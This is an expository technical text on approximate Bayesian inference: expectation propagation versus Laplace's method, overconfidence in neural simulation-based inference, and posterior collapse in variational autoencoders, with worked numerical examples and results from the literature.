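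*Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) compares EP with Laplace's method, which centres a Gaussian on the posterior's peak and takes its width from the curvature there. It illustrates the difference with one latent value, an N(0, 25) prior and one positive label. The figures below follow from that set-up.

| | Exact posterior | EP | Laplace |
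|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of f | 3.91 | 3.91 | 1.85 |
| Variance of f | 9.70 | 9.70 | 5.47 |
| Probability that f is negative | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| Probability that the next label at this input is +1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The posterior's peak lies close to zero while most of its probability lies further out, so Laplace's method centres its Gaussian in the wrong place and predicts too cautiously. Kuss and Rasmussen argue that this gap widens with the number of inputs, because a high-dimensional Gaussian has most of its mass in a thin shell far from its centre.

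They checked EP and Laplace's method against long MCMC runs. To estimate the marginal likelihood, or evidence, Z, they used annealed importance sampling, which moves from the prior to the posterior in thousands of small steps and multiplies together the estimated changes in Z. One task was telling handwritten 3s from 5s, with 767 training images. EP's predictive probabilities agreed very well with MCMC's, and its log evidence matched the sampled value to within the sampler's error, which was less than one unit. For one training image, EP gave one class a probability below 0.1 per cent, as the MCMC samples suggested, while Laplace's method gave it about 18 per cent.

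The difference barely affects the error rate, which depends only on the sign of the mean. On a data set for classifying crabs by sex, both methods misclassified 2 per cent of cases, but EP's probabilities gave 0.908 bits of information per test label beyond random guessing, compared with 0.682 for Laplace's. On a diabetes data set the two were nearly equal, at 0.253 and 0.252.

Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) included reverse KL in a larger comparison, *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*. They ran seven methods in 96 trials, one for each combination of six data sets, two likelihoods and eight kinds of prior covariance. In each trial they recorded the most information each method extracted at any setting of the prior's parameters, and they counted how often each method fell below the median of the seven.

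| Method | Trials below the median | Running time (Laplace = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 54 | 1 |
| EP | 0 | 10 |
| Reverse KL, Gaussian with correlations | 0 | 150 |
| Reverse KL, with a bound on each likelihood factor | 15 | 8 |
| Reverse KL, factorized | 48 | 4 |
| MCMC reference | – | over 500 |

Of the two remaining methods, a regression that treats the labels as real numbers fell below the median in 96 trials, and a simplified scheme from statistical physics did so in 51.

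The direction of KL therefore made little difference to predictions. When the approximating family allowed correlations, reverse KL never fell below the median either, and on the digits its best score was 0.01 bits higher than EP's. Its variances were slightly too small and its predictions slightly overconfident. The reverse-KL methods that did badly had a further restriction, such as a factorized family. All these scores are a best case because the prior's parameters were chosen using the test labels, which an analyst would not have in practice.

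The usual way to select parameters is to maximize the estimated evidence, and EP had a clearer advantage there. Reverse KL gives only the ELBO, which is far below the log evidence when the posterior is skewed. Nickisch and Rasmussen call parameter selection by this bound problematic, although they conclude that both reverse KL and EP allow faithful model selection. The first judgement fits their plots better, since the bound was not highest where the predictions were best.

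They also computed the KL divergence for a problem with two latent values. EP and the best possible Gaussian both scored 0.118, the reverse-KL Gaussian scored 0.161 and Laplace scored 0.557. These must be forward KL divergences, since the reverse-KL fit would otherwise have scored lowest. The gap between local and global fitting, obvious in the example of the repeated report, was therefore too small here to show at three decimal places.

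### Divergence and negative variances

In general, EP is not guaranteed to converge. Minka shows that a fixed point exists whenever the factors are bounded, but the updates may diverge if they start too far from it. Both classification studies report that EP converged every time with likelihoods of this kind, but neither proves convergence.

A stand-in can also have a negative variance. In Minka's test problem, each observation comes with equal probability from N(x, 1) or from N(0, 10), which represents clutter. Suppose the cavity is N(0, 1) and the observation is 3. The probability that it came from N(x, 1) is then 27 per cent. If it did, the belief should move to N(1.5, 0.5), and if not, it should stay at N(0, 1). The mixture of the two has a variance of 1.31, so the observation has made the belief wider, and its stand-in must have a precision of 1/1.31 − 1 = −0.24.

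A negative precision in an approximate factor correctly records evidence that increases uncertainty, and q is still a proper Gaussian. A problem arises if EP later removes a different approximate factor and the remaining precisions sum to less than zero. The cavity is then no longer a distribution, and with clutter factors the hybrid (the cavity times the exact factor) has no mean or variance to match.

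This cannot happen in the classifier above, because multiplying a Gaussian by a factor whose logarithm is concave, as it is for Φ, never increases the variance. This follows from a theorem by Brascamp and Lieb, which Dehaene and Barthelmé (2015) use in *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit*. EP's success in classification is therefore weak evidence about how it performs on models with outliers or mixtures.

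A common remedy for unstable updates is damping, or moving only part of the way to each new value. Dehaene and Barthelmé analyse a simplified EP in which all n observations share one stand-in, and give a variant that moves 1/n of the way at each update. Both versions have the same fixed points, so the smaller steps may help EP converge but cannot make the answer more accurate.

Another option is to abandon the updates and search for EP's fixed points directly. These are the stationary points of an energy function, and Minka suggests finding them by gradient descent or a similar method when EP fails to converge. He adds that such failures usually mean the Gaussian family is a poor match for the posterior, so the analyst should reconsider the family first. Convergence does not guarantee an accurate approximation, since EP converged without difficulty on the repeated report and still got the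 variance wrong.

### Averaging over peaks, or choosing one

Whether EP averages over separate peaks depends on how the peaks are divided among the factors and on where the algorithm starts. People often expect it to average over them because each step matches a mean and a variance.

With a prior broad enough to ignore, one reading from the instrument that cannot detect sign gives a factor with peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. Because this is the only factor, EP returns the global fit, N(0, 10). A second identical reading makes the posterior almost exactly an equal mixture of N(−3, 0.5) and N(3, 0.5). With flat initial stand-ins, EP converges to about N(0, 9.0), close to the global fit of N(0, 9.5). If both stand-ins start at N(3, 1), it converges to about N(3, 0.5) and misses the peak at −3, which holds half of the posterior mass.

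In the second run, the cavity is already concentrated on the right-hand peak. The exact factor has a peak at −3, but the cavity gives that region so little mass that the hybrid has almost none there either. Forward KL penalizes q for missing mass under the hybrid, so it barely penalizes q for missing the peak at −3.

Minka found this behaviour in a clutter problem with 20 observations and a three-peaked posterior. Ordinary EP did not converge. A restricted version converged but, like Laplace's method and variational Bayes, captured only one peak. Dehaene and Barthelmé prove that every sufficiently sharp peak has its own EP fixed point. Choosing EP for its forward-KL steps therefore does not guarantee that q covers all modes.

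### What more data guarantees

Dehaene and Barthelmé's main result is more favourable to EP. As data accumulate, the cavity becomes so narrow that the log of each exact factor is nearly quadratic across its width. EP's updates then approach those of Newton's method, which looks for a peak by repeatedly fitting a parabola to the log density and moving to the top of the parabola. If the posterior tends to a Gaussian, as it usually does in a model with a fixed number of unknowns, one of EP's fixed points converges to that Gaussian.

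The link to Newton's method also explains why expectation propagation can be unstable, since Newton's method can diverge from a poor starting point. *Expectation-Propagation for Bayesian Empirical Likelihood Inference* (2025) uses the same link to derive convergence conditions, which still require starting near the posterior's peak.

But the theorem does not explain EP's results in classification. A Gaussian process classifier has a latent value for every observation, so the number of unknowns grows with the data and the proof does not apply. Dehaene and Barthelmé regard this as a limitation of the proof, not of EP. In the limit that the theorem covers, EP and Laplace's method give the same Gaussian. EP's advantage in the experiments came from posteriors still far from that limit. Where the posterior was nearly Gaussian, Nickisch and Rasmussen found that the choice of method hardly mattered.

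## Inference networks trained on simulated data

Expectation propagation has to evaluate the factors that make up the posterior, which is impossible for many scientific models. For example, a program that simulates an epidemic can generate data for any infection rate, but nobody can calculate the probability that it would generate a particular outbreak. Analysts can still fit an approximate posterior for such a model by training a neural network to minimize forward KL on simulated hypotheses and data.

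### From posterior samples to simulated pairs

Write x for a data set and q(h|x) for the distribution that the network outputs for it. For a single x, minimizing forward KL requires posterior samples. This requirement disappears if the analyst averages the divergence over data sets drawn from the model:

E_p(x)[KL(p(h|x)||q(h|x))] = C − E_p(h,x)[log q(h|x)].

The constant C is the average of log p(h|x), which does not depend on q. The other term is an average over pairs of a hypothesis and a data set. Drawing a hypothesis from the prior and simulating data from it gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing a data set and then a hypothesis from its posterior, so simulated pairs are enough to estimate this average. Training adjusts the network to give each hypothesis a higher probability when the input is the data simulated from it.

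The greenhouse example shows why this works. Suppose the owner simulates three nights a million times, drawing the explanation from the prior each time. About 177,600 of the simulations will show frost on all three nights: 102,400 with a failing heater, 75,000 with a faulty thermometer and 200 with an open vent. For those data, the average of log q is highest when the network outputs each explanation's share of the 177,600, and these shares (0.577, 0.422 and 0.001) are the posterior probabilities.

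This kind of training dates from the 1990s. *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) describes a network whose recognition connections turn an input into an internal representation, while its generative connections run the other way. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce an artificial input, and the algorithm adjusts the recognition connections to make the representation behind that input more probable. In the wake phase, the network processes real inputs and the algorithm adjusts the generative connections. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) criticizes wake-sleep for training the two sets of connections on different objectives. Another drawback is that the artificial inputs may look little like the real ones, because the generative connections are still being trained.

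Neural posterior estimation (NPE) keeps the sleep phase and replaces the learned generative model with a fixed scientific simulator. The network is usually a normalizing flow conditioned on x. Once trained, it produces an approximate posterior for new data almost instantly.

### Rare hypotheses and rare data

The identity concerns an average over simulated data. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues point out that a rule that is best for each data set also minimizes the average under any weighting that gives every data set some weight. But a real network has limited flexibility and limited training data, so it will tend to be most accurate for the data sets that the simulator produces often.

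An inference network can greatly underestimate the probability of a rare hypothesis with little effect on its average forward KL. Suppose a fault has a prior probability of one in 100,000 and always triggers an alarm, and that the alarm also goes off by chance in one of every 100,000 fault-free simulations. When the alarm sounds, the posterior probability of the fault is about one half. A network that ignored the alarm would give the fault a probability of one in 100,000, which is 50,000 times too low. But the alarm sounds in about 20 of every million simulations, so this error raises the average forward KL by only 0.0001 nats.

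The analyst could simulate the fault in half of the runs, giving 500,000 examples of it, and then correct the network's odds for the true prior. But the alarm would still sound in only about five of the fault-free runs, so the training data would contain little information about false alarms. The analyst would also have to know in advance which hypothesis to oversample.

### Fitting the posterior for the observed data

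Several methods minimize forward KL for the observed data without using simulated data. They need a prior and likelihood that can be computed, which rules out many simulators. They also need approximate posterior samples, and their errors depend on where those samples come from.

*Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) draws several hypotheses from the inference network itself. Each draw gets an importance weight, prior times likelihood divided by q, and dividing the weights by their sum removes the unknown Z. The gradient is biased for any finite number of draws, but the bias vanishes as the number grows. If the weights were not divided by their sum, the gradient would be correct on average up to a constant factor, but Naesseth, Lindsten and Blei (2020) warn in *Markovian Score Climbing* that its variance can be high enough to prevent good convergence.

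Importance weights cannot in practice restore a peak that q has lost. Suppose the posterior has equal peaks N(−10, 1) and N(10, 1), and q has settled on N(10, 1). The weight of a draw z is

p(z)/q(z) = ½(1 + e^(−20z)).

A draw near −10 would have an enormous weight, but the chance of q producing a draw even below zero is less than 10⁻²³. In practice, every draw has a weight of almost exactly one half. After normalization the weights are equal, so the update becomes an average of the gradient of log q over draws from q. That average is zero apart from sampling noise, so q stays where it is. Its forward KL is 99 nats, compared with 1.6 for the best single Gaussian. Equal weights usually indicate a good fit, so the analyst would not see a problem in them. If the peaks were at ±3, about one in 740 draws from a q fitted to one peak would cross the midpoint, so q could recover.

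Reweighting can also make q far too narrow. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, tested it on "two moons", a problem whose posterior is two facing crescents with a gap between them. Within 1,000 gradient steps, q had shrunk almost to a point. Drawing half of the proposals from the prior helped, but the fit was still poor.

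They conjecture that the cause is a feedback loop in which q supplies the samples that determine how q changes. In a one-dimensional example, they used 10,000 draws to calculate the weighted average of −log q that corresponds to the reweighted gradient. Lower values are better, and a spike with a standard deviation of 0.0001 scored −4.7, compared with 1.4 for the exact posterior. Training does not minimize this quantity directly, so the example makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

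Markovian score climbing takes its samples from an MCMC chain. At each step, the algorithm keeps one hypothesis from the previous step and adds new draws from q. It then picks one of these hypotheses with probability proportional to its importance weight, and adjusts q to make the chosen hypothesis more probable. Because the chain continues from step to step instead of restarting, the bias disappears in the long run. Naesseth and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, q converges to a local optimum of forward KL.

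The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. The fresh hypotheses still come from q, so if both q and the chain start near 10 in the two-peak example, the chain will not reach −10 in any practical number of steps. The hypotheses can come from the prior instead, but most will then be poor.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) finds its samples without using q. It draws a population of hypotheses from the prior and raises the influence of the likelihood in stages. At each stage, it copies hypotheses with high weights, drops those with low weights, and moves those that remain by small random steps. McNamara and colleagues trained q on the final population, averaging over many runs to reduce the bias of a single run. This method, SMC-Wake, was the only one they tested that recovered the shape of the two moons. On simulated galaxy spectra with 11 unknowns, its fit was somewhat wider than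 the result of a long MCMC run, as expected from forward KL.

| Method | Source of the hypotheses | Data used in training | Main error in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep phase, NPE | Prior | Simulated | Few examples of rare cases |
| Reweighted wake phase | Current q | Observed | Bias with finitely many draws; lost peaks stay lost |
| Markovian score climbing | Markov chain with proposals from q | Observed | Bias until the chain has explored the posterior |
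| SMC-Wake | Prior, moved towards the posterior in stages | Observed | Bias that shrinks with more runs; high computing cost |

In a test with 50 unknowns, a version of SMC-Wake reached a forward KL of 1,387 nats after 40,000 gradient steps, while Markovian score climbing reached 2,339 nats after 500,000 steps. Both results are very poor, because the variational family could match the posterior almost exactly.

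McNamara and colleagues also found that 100 SMC runs of 100 hypotheses each gave a much better fit than one run of 10,000. In the single run, a few hypotheses held most of the weight, and q overfitted to them. Rare hypotheses remain difficult for SMC too. A population of 100 draws from the prior has only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a particular hypothesis with a prior probability of one in 100,000, and SMC's small random steps may never reach it.

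### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Simulation makes forward KL easy to minimize, so NPE might seem likely to give cautious posteriors. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured whether NPE and six other methods do.

Two of the methods, NPE and neural ratio estimation, were amortized. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of hypotheses and data from mismatched ones and derives the posterior from the classifier's output. Three were sequential methods, which alternate between fitting an approximation and running new simulations where that approximation puts its mass. The remaining two were versions of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which keeps the hypotheses whose simulated data resemble the observed data.

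Five of the seven tasks were a toy problem, a queue, an epidemic on a grid, a predator–prey model and a particle-collision experiment. The two astronomy tasks were inferring the mass of dark matter particles from streams of stars and inferring the masses of two black holes from gravitational waves. No task had more than three unknowns. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

Hermans and colleagues trained five networks for each amortized method and simulation budget. They then simulated at least 5,000 new data sets and counted how often the credible region contained the parameter values that generated the data. For the other methods, they had to repeat the whole inference for every test case, so they used only 300 cases and skipped the astronomical tasks. With 300 cases, a measured coverage of 90 per cent has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so small shortfalls in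 coverage for those methods could be due to chance.

They plotted interval coverage for credible levels from 5 to 95 per cent. Every method fell below the stated level on at least one task. The shortfall tended to be worse with few simulations and for the non-amortized methods, but running many simulations did not guarantee adequate coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network, although the averaged posterior could still be overconfident.

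These curves do not show whether a method dropped a peak or made a single peak too narrow. Not all of them are relevant to forward KL, since ratio estimation trains a classifier and ABC does not minimize a divergence. NPE's overconfidence is the result that needs explaining.

### Why a mass-covering objective gave narrow posteriors

A small forward KL does guarantee reasonable average coverage. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) show in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* that if the divergence, averaged over all possible simulated data, is D nats, the average coverage differs from the stated level by at most √(D/2). An average divergence of 0.01 nats therefore keeps average coverage within about 7 percentage points of the stated level.

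But training minimizes the average loss over a finite set of simulations, and a network can reduce that average by putting narrow peaks on the hypotheses in the set. If the network were flexible enough to narrow those peaks indefinitely, the training loss would fall without limit while the true forward KL got worse. Laplante and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to this kind of overfitting.

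The effect appears even in the simplest case. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian, and an analyst who does not know its mean or variance fits a Gaussian to a few samples by maximizing the average of log q. The family is correct and the optimizer finds the exact maximum. The nominal 95 per cent interval has an average coverage of 82 per cent with 5 samples and 89 per cent with 10. The fitted variance tends to be too small, and the interval does not account for error in the fitted mean. A network can combine information from similar data sets, but with 1,024 simulations it may have few that resemble the observed data.

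The sequential methods can also reinforce their own errors. If an early approximation wrongly excludes a region, the next round runs few simulations there, and the following approximation can become even more overconfident. As in reweighted wake-sleep, the current fit determines which samples are available to correct it. Hermans and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the sequential methods' poor coverage.

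### Attempts to widen the posteriors

Several later methods deliberately favour wider posteriors. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) argues that overstating uncertainty is the less harmful error in science, because it only delays the rejection of a wrong hypothesis, while understating it can lead to the rejection of a correct one. He describes balancing, which adds a penalty during training to make the network less confident. In his experiments, the resulting posteriors were often close to calibrated or too wide. For simulators that take a lot of computation to run, he also proposes averaging over many plausible settings of the network's weights, which reduced overconfidence when few simulations were available.

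Laplante and colleagues tested balancing and found it less reliable. Of four standard tasks, ordinary NPE was overconfident on two, even with larger simulation budgets, and had nearly correct average coverage on the other two. Balanced NPE was still overconfident on two tasks when simulations were scarce, and became much too cautious on two when they were plentiful. These comparisons didn't use early stopping, a common safeguard against overfitting, so the main results for ordinary NPE may be worse than a careful user would get.

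Their own method minimizes the worst-case average loss over all distributions close to that of the simulated set. In practice, this adds a penalty when log q changes sharply around the training pairs, which discourages narrow peaks. Coverage was cautious or nearly correct on the four tasks, except that the method was slightly overconfident on the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations.

The difference was larger in a cosmology problem with two unknowns and only 900 training simulations. Ordinary NPE was severely overconfident, balanced NPE's coverage was still well below the stated level, and the new method's coverage was closest to it. The test set had 100 simulations, so a coverage estimate near 90 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

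The theory behind the method gives an upper bound on the true loss only if the penalty is strong enough. Laplante and colleagues found that the penalty strength they could prove sufficient was far too conservative to use. They chose a weaker one by testing on held-out simulations, so the guarantee does not apply to the fits they report.

Other results suggest that ordinary training often works when the task is easy or there are enough simulations. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), NPE trained on 5,000 simulations of a damped oscillator had coverage only slightly below the stated levels. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trained a single network to model both the hypotheses and the data. With 30,000 simulations per task, its posterior intervals had close to the stated coverage on most tasks, but it was clearly overconfident on one whose data included 92 coordinates of irrelevant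 noise.

All these figures are averages over hypotheses drawn from the prior. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior would pass a test of average coverage, so good coverage alone does not show that a posterior is accurate. *RECAP* (2026) points out that correct average coverage also does not imply correct coverage for each hypothesis. If a network always excluded the fault with a prior probability of one in 100,000, its average coverage would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points. Even the largest tests by Hermans and colleagues, with 100,000 simulated cases, would contain only about one example of such a fault. An analyst who suspected this problem could simulate many data sets from the fault and measure coverage on those.

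## Variational autoencoders that ignore their latent variables

The simulators in the previous section were fixed, so only the approximate posterior could be wrong. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns the model and the approximate posterior together, so the approximation can match the posterior exactly even when the learned model makes that posterior useless.

### Training a model along with its posterior

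A VAE assumes that each observation x is generated from an unobserved latent variable z. For a sentence, z might be a list of 32 numbers that capture its topic and style. The prior p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian. One neural network, the decoder, maps z to a distribution over observations, p(x|z). Another, the encoder (or inference network), takes x and outputs an approximate posterior q(z|x), usually a factorized Gaussian.

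Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO, which has two equivalent forms:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)||p(z))

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x)||p(z|x)).

The upper line splits the ELBO into a reconstruction term, which measures how well the decoder recovers x from a z drawn by the encoder, and the distance of q from the prior. To pass information about x through z, q must differ from the prior, which lowers the ELBO. The lower line is the form used earlier, where the model was fixed and raising the ELBO could only improve q. In a VAE, the decoder's parameters also affect the posterior that q must match. Training can therefore reduce the mismatch by improving the encoder or by changing the decoder until its posterior is easier to approximate.

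Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder outputs the prior for every input x. The KL term in the training objective is then zero, and the latent variable z carries no information about x. Often only some of the latent dimensions collapse.

A collapsed q is as wide as the prior, whereas a reverse-KL fit that has dropped a peak is too narrow. The collapsed q may also be exact. If the decoder has stopped using z, p(x|z) is the same for every z, so by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. A long MCMC run would return the same answer. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) finds the same behaviour in a linear model whose posterior is easy to compute, and therefore prefers the name "latent variable collapse".

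### Decoders that can do without the latent variable

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained a VAE on text and found that q equalled the prior in nearly every run. They attributed this to the strength of their autoregressive decoder, which predicted each word from the words before it and could therefore represent any distribution over sentences without z.

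To see why the decoder's strength matters, suppose each observation is a pair of bits, either 00 or 11 with equal probability, and z is a single bit with a 50:50 prior. The table gives the best ELBO for two decoders, each with and without z.

| Decoder | Uses z | Reconstruction | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits independent given z | No | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Bits independent given z | Yes | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
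| Second bit predicted from the first | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Second bit predicted from the first | Yes | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The weak decoder needs z to make the bits agree. The strong decoder gains nothing from using z, because the improvement in reconstruction exactly equals the increase in the KL term. This tie holds only if the encoder is perfect. Any encoder error lowers the ELBO of the version that uses z, so in practice the objective favours ignoring z.

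Bowman and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the previous words from the decoder. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the KL term rose from 2 nats to 15. The VAE's test negative log likelihood (lower is better) was at most 125, compared with 135 for an equally restricted model without z. But an unrestricted model without z scored 100, so the restriction made the latent variable useful by making the decoder much worse.

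### An encoder that falls behind

In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) studied how training reaches the collapsed state. They used synthetic sequences and a one-dimensional z so they could calculate the mean of the model's true posterior for each of 500 data points and compare it with the encoder's mean.

The means of the true posterior and of the encoder's approximation q both started at zero for every data point. Early in training, the true posterior means spread out, which shows that the decoder had begun to use z, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. The true posterior then moved back to the prior, and training ended in collapse. He et al. propose that the mismatch between q and the true posterior led the decoder to stop using z before the encoder had learned to match it.

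They tested this by updating the encoder many times, roughly 30 to 100, before each decoder update. Once the information that z carried about x stopped rising, usually within five epochs, they returned to ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training alone, this raised the KL term on a set of Yahoo texts from 0 to 5.6 nats and improved the test negative log likelihood from 329.0 to 328.2. Both runs used the same model and objective, so the ordinary run had missed a better solution. Better inference can sometimes prevent a decoder from learning to ignore z, though it cannot help once the decoder already does.

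### The shape of the likelihood

Encoder lag cannot fully explain collapse, because collapse also occurs with exact inference. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analyses a VAE with a linear decoder, where x equals Wz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. This model is called probabilistic principal component analysis.

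Suppose the data have three uncorrelated directions with variances 4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model has two latent variables. If a latent variable has weight w on a direction, the model's variance there is w² + σ². The log likelihood is highest when this variance matches the data variance. If σ² already exceeds the data variance, any non-zero w makes the match worse, so the best w is zero and that latent variable collapses. Otherwise, the best w² is the data variance minus σ², and the average KL from the prior is half the logarithm of the data variance divided by σ².

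| Fixed noise variance | KL, first latent variable | KL, second latent variable | Log likelihood per data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −6.44 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | −4.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.80 | −3.45 |

The encoder is exact in every row, so the ELBO equals the log likelihood. With the noise variance fixed at 1, the second variable collapses in the best possible fit.

Learning the noise variance removes the problem here. If both weights start at almost zero, the best σ² is the average of the three variances, 1.53. This is below 4, so the first weight grows. The best σ² then falls to the average of the remaining two, 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the second weight grows as well. Lucas and colleagues also proved that for a linear VAE the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. The KL term, which most earlier papers had blamed, therefore does not cause the problem in the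 linear case.

They then trained deep VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99 per cent of the inputs.

| Noise variance, fixed or initial | Collapsed, noise fixed | Collapsed, noise learned | ELBO, noise learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | −1,011 |
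| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | −1,031 |

The fixed-noise column follows the linear theory, but the learned-noise column does not, because its results depend on the starting value. This dependence suggests local optima that the linear model lacks. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) also traces part of the problem to bad local minima in deep autoencoders. The pattern was less regular on photographs of faces, where 3 per cent of dimensions collapsed at a fixed variance of 1 and 33 per cent at 0.1. The best ELBO on MNIST came from a model with nearly half its dimensions collapsed, so a low rate of collapse alone does not indicate a good model.

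In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive that VAEs in general collapse when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which is 4 in the linear example. They describe a discontinuity in the KL divergence at this threshold, but in the linear example the divergence falls continuously to zero and only its slope jumps.

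### Non-identifiability

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, give a condition that covers all these cases. A latent variable z is non-identifiable if the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of z. They prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if z is non-identifiable. The proof is a few lines of Bayes' rule, because multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling leaves it unchanged if and only if the likelihood is constant in z.

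A VAE with a binary latent variable z can fit data from two well-separated clusters in two ways. One set of parameters assigns a cluster to each value of z. Another uses a flexible decoder to generate both clusters whatever the value of z, so z carries no information about the data. Both sets maximize the likelihood, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to choose the first, however much data is available.

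The theorem describes the collapsed state but not why training ends there, so it is compatible with both strong decoders and lagging encoders as causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the case in which only the approximate posterior has collapsed.

One proposed remedy is a decoder that must give a different distribution for each value of z. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it raised the KL term from 0.2 to 1.6 nats and the test log likelihood from −258.8 to −242.3. On text, the model used z more, but the fit barely changed. The log likelihood on Yahoo was −519.5, against −519.7 for an ordinary VAE and −518.6 for the method of He and colleagues. Training is also slower, because it needs gradients of gradients.

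The constraint rules out exact collapse but still permits a posterior that is practically indistinguishable from the prior. In the linear model with a noise variance of 1, for example, a weight of 0.001 gives a different distribution for each z, but the posterior variance is 0.999999, compared with a prior variance of 1.

### What the remedies change

Junxian He and colleagues compared several remedies on the Yahoo texts. All the models in the table except the convolutional one used the same kind of recurrent decoder.

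| Training | Negative log likelihood | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without z | 328.0 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 |
| KL warm-up | 328.6 | 0.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 |
| Convolutional decoder (earlier result) | at most 332.1 | 10.0 |
| Extra encoder steps | 328.2 | 5.6 |
| Extra encoder steps and warm-up | 326.7 | 5.7 |

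KL warm-up, which Bowman and colleagues introduced, multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The final objective stays the same. In the linear model, a weight of b has the same effect on the fit as multiplying the noise variance by b. With a noise variance of 1, the second latent variable is active while the weight is below 0.5 and collapses once the weight passes 0.5. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues, 2019) reports the same behavior in image models, where the KL term collapsed as the weight approached 1.

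Keeping the weight low avoids the second collapse but permanently changes the objective. *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (2019) warns that approximate posteriors may then shrink to single points. In the linear model with a noise variance of 1, a weight of 0.2 makes q overconfident. It gives the first latent variable a variance of 0.05, while the model's own posterior variance is 0.21.

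Another option is to set a minimum KL. With "free bits", from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), training ignores the KL term whenever it is below a threshold. This made a 24-layer image model use its latent variables more fully, but Razavi and colleagues found the method difficult to tune. Their delta-VAE instead makes a KL of zero impossible by pairing a correlated prior with a factorized q. For two latent variables with a correlation of 0.9, the KL cannot fall below 0.83 nats, the same figure as for the correlated pair fitted by reverse KL earlier, where the same mismatch shrank the variances.

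However, a positive KL does not guarantee an informative z, because an encoder could meet the minimum with a q that differs from the prior but is the same for every x. Razavi and colleagues therefore also tested z with a linear classifier, which identified the object from z alone in 68 per cent of small images from ten classes. The latent variable did not improve the overall fit, as the two-bit example predicts for a strong decoder. The delta-VAE matched their decoder without z on these images, at 2.83 bits per dimension, and was slightly worse on text, at 3.58 nats per token against 3.55.

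Training with extra encoder steps gave the best results in the Yahoo comparison but took 2.2 times as long as training an ordinary VAE. The best model was only 1.3 nats better than the language model without z. The method addresses encoder lag, so it could not help the linear model with its noise variance fixed too high.

Researchers are still proposing remedies. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, add a loss that controls collapse at individual data points without restricting the network's architecture. *λ-VAE* (2026) gives another formal account of the problem and bases a remedy on it.

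### Latent reasoning in language models

Some recent language models do their intermediate reasoning in continuous vectors instead of text. *ReGuLaR* (2026) treats these vectors as latent variables and trains them with an ELBO. Most of the network acts as the encoder, and the layer that outputs words acts as the decoder. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) still notes that autoregressive decoders can ignore latent variables, the risk that Bowman and colleagues identified.

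The opposite fault can also occur. In *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. During training, the encoder receives both the question and the correct answer, while a learned prior receives only the question. The encoder can copy the answer into z. The decoder then does well in training, but in use it has to rely on the prior.

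Suppose the answer is yes or no, and the encoder outputs N(3, 1) for yes and N(−3, 1) for no. If the prior network cannot predict the answer from the question, the Gaussian that minimizes the ELBO's average KL term is N(0, 10), the wide fit from the two-peak example. Many of its draws fall between the two peaks, where the decoder had little training.

Their remedy adds a second term, KL(prior||q), which trains the encoder to stay close to what the prior can produce. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the term reduces leakage of the answer into the prior, though it does not eliminate it. They report an average gain of 10.83 on BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks.

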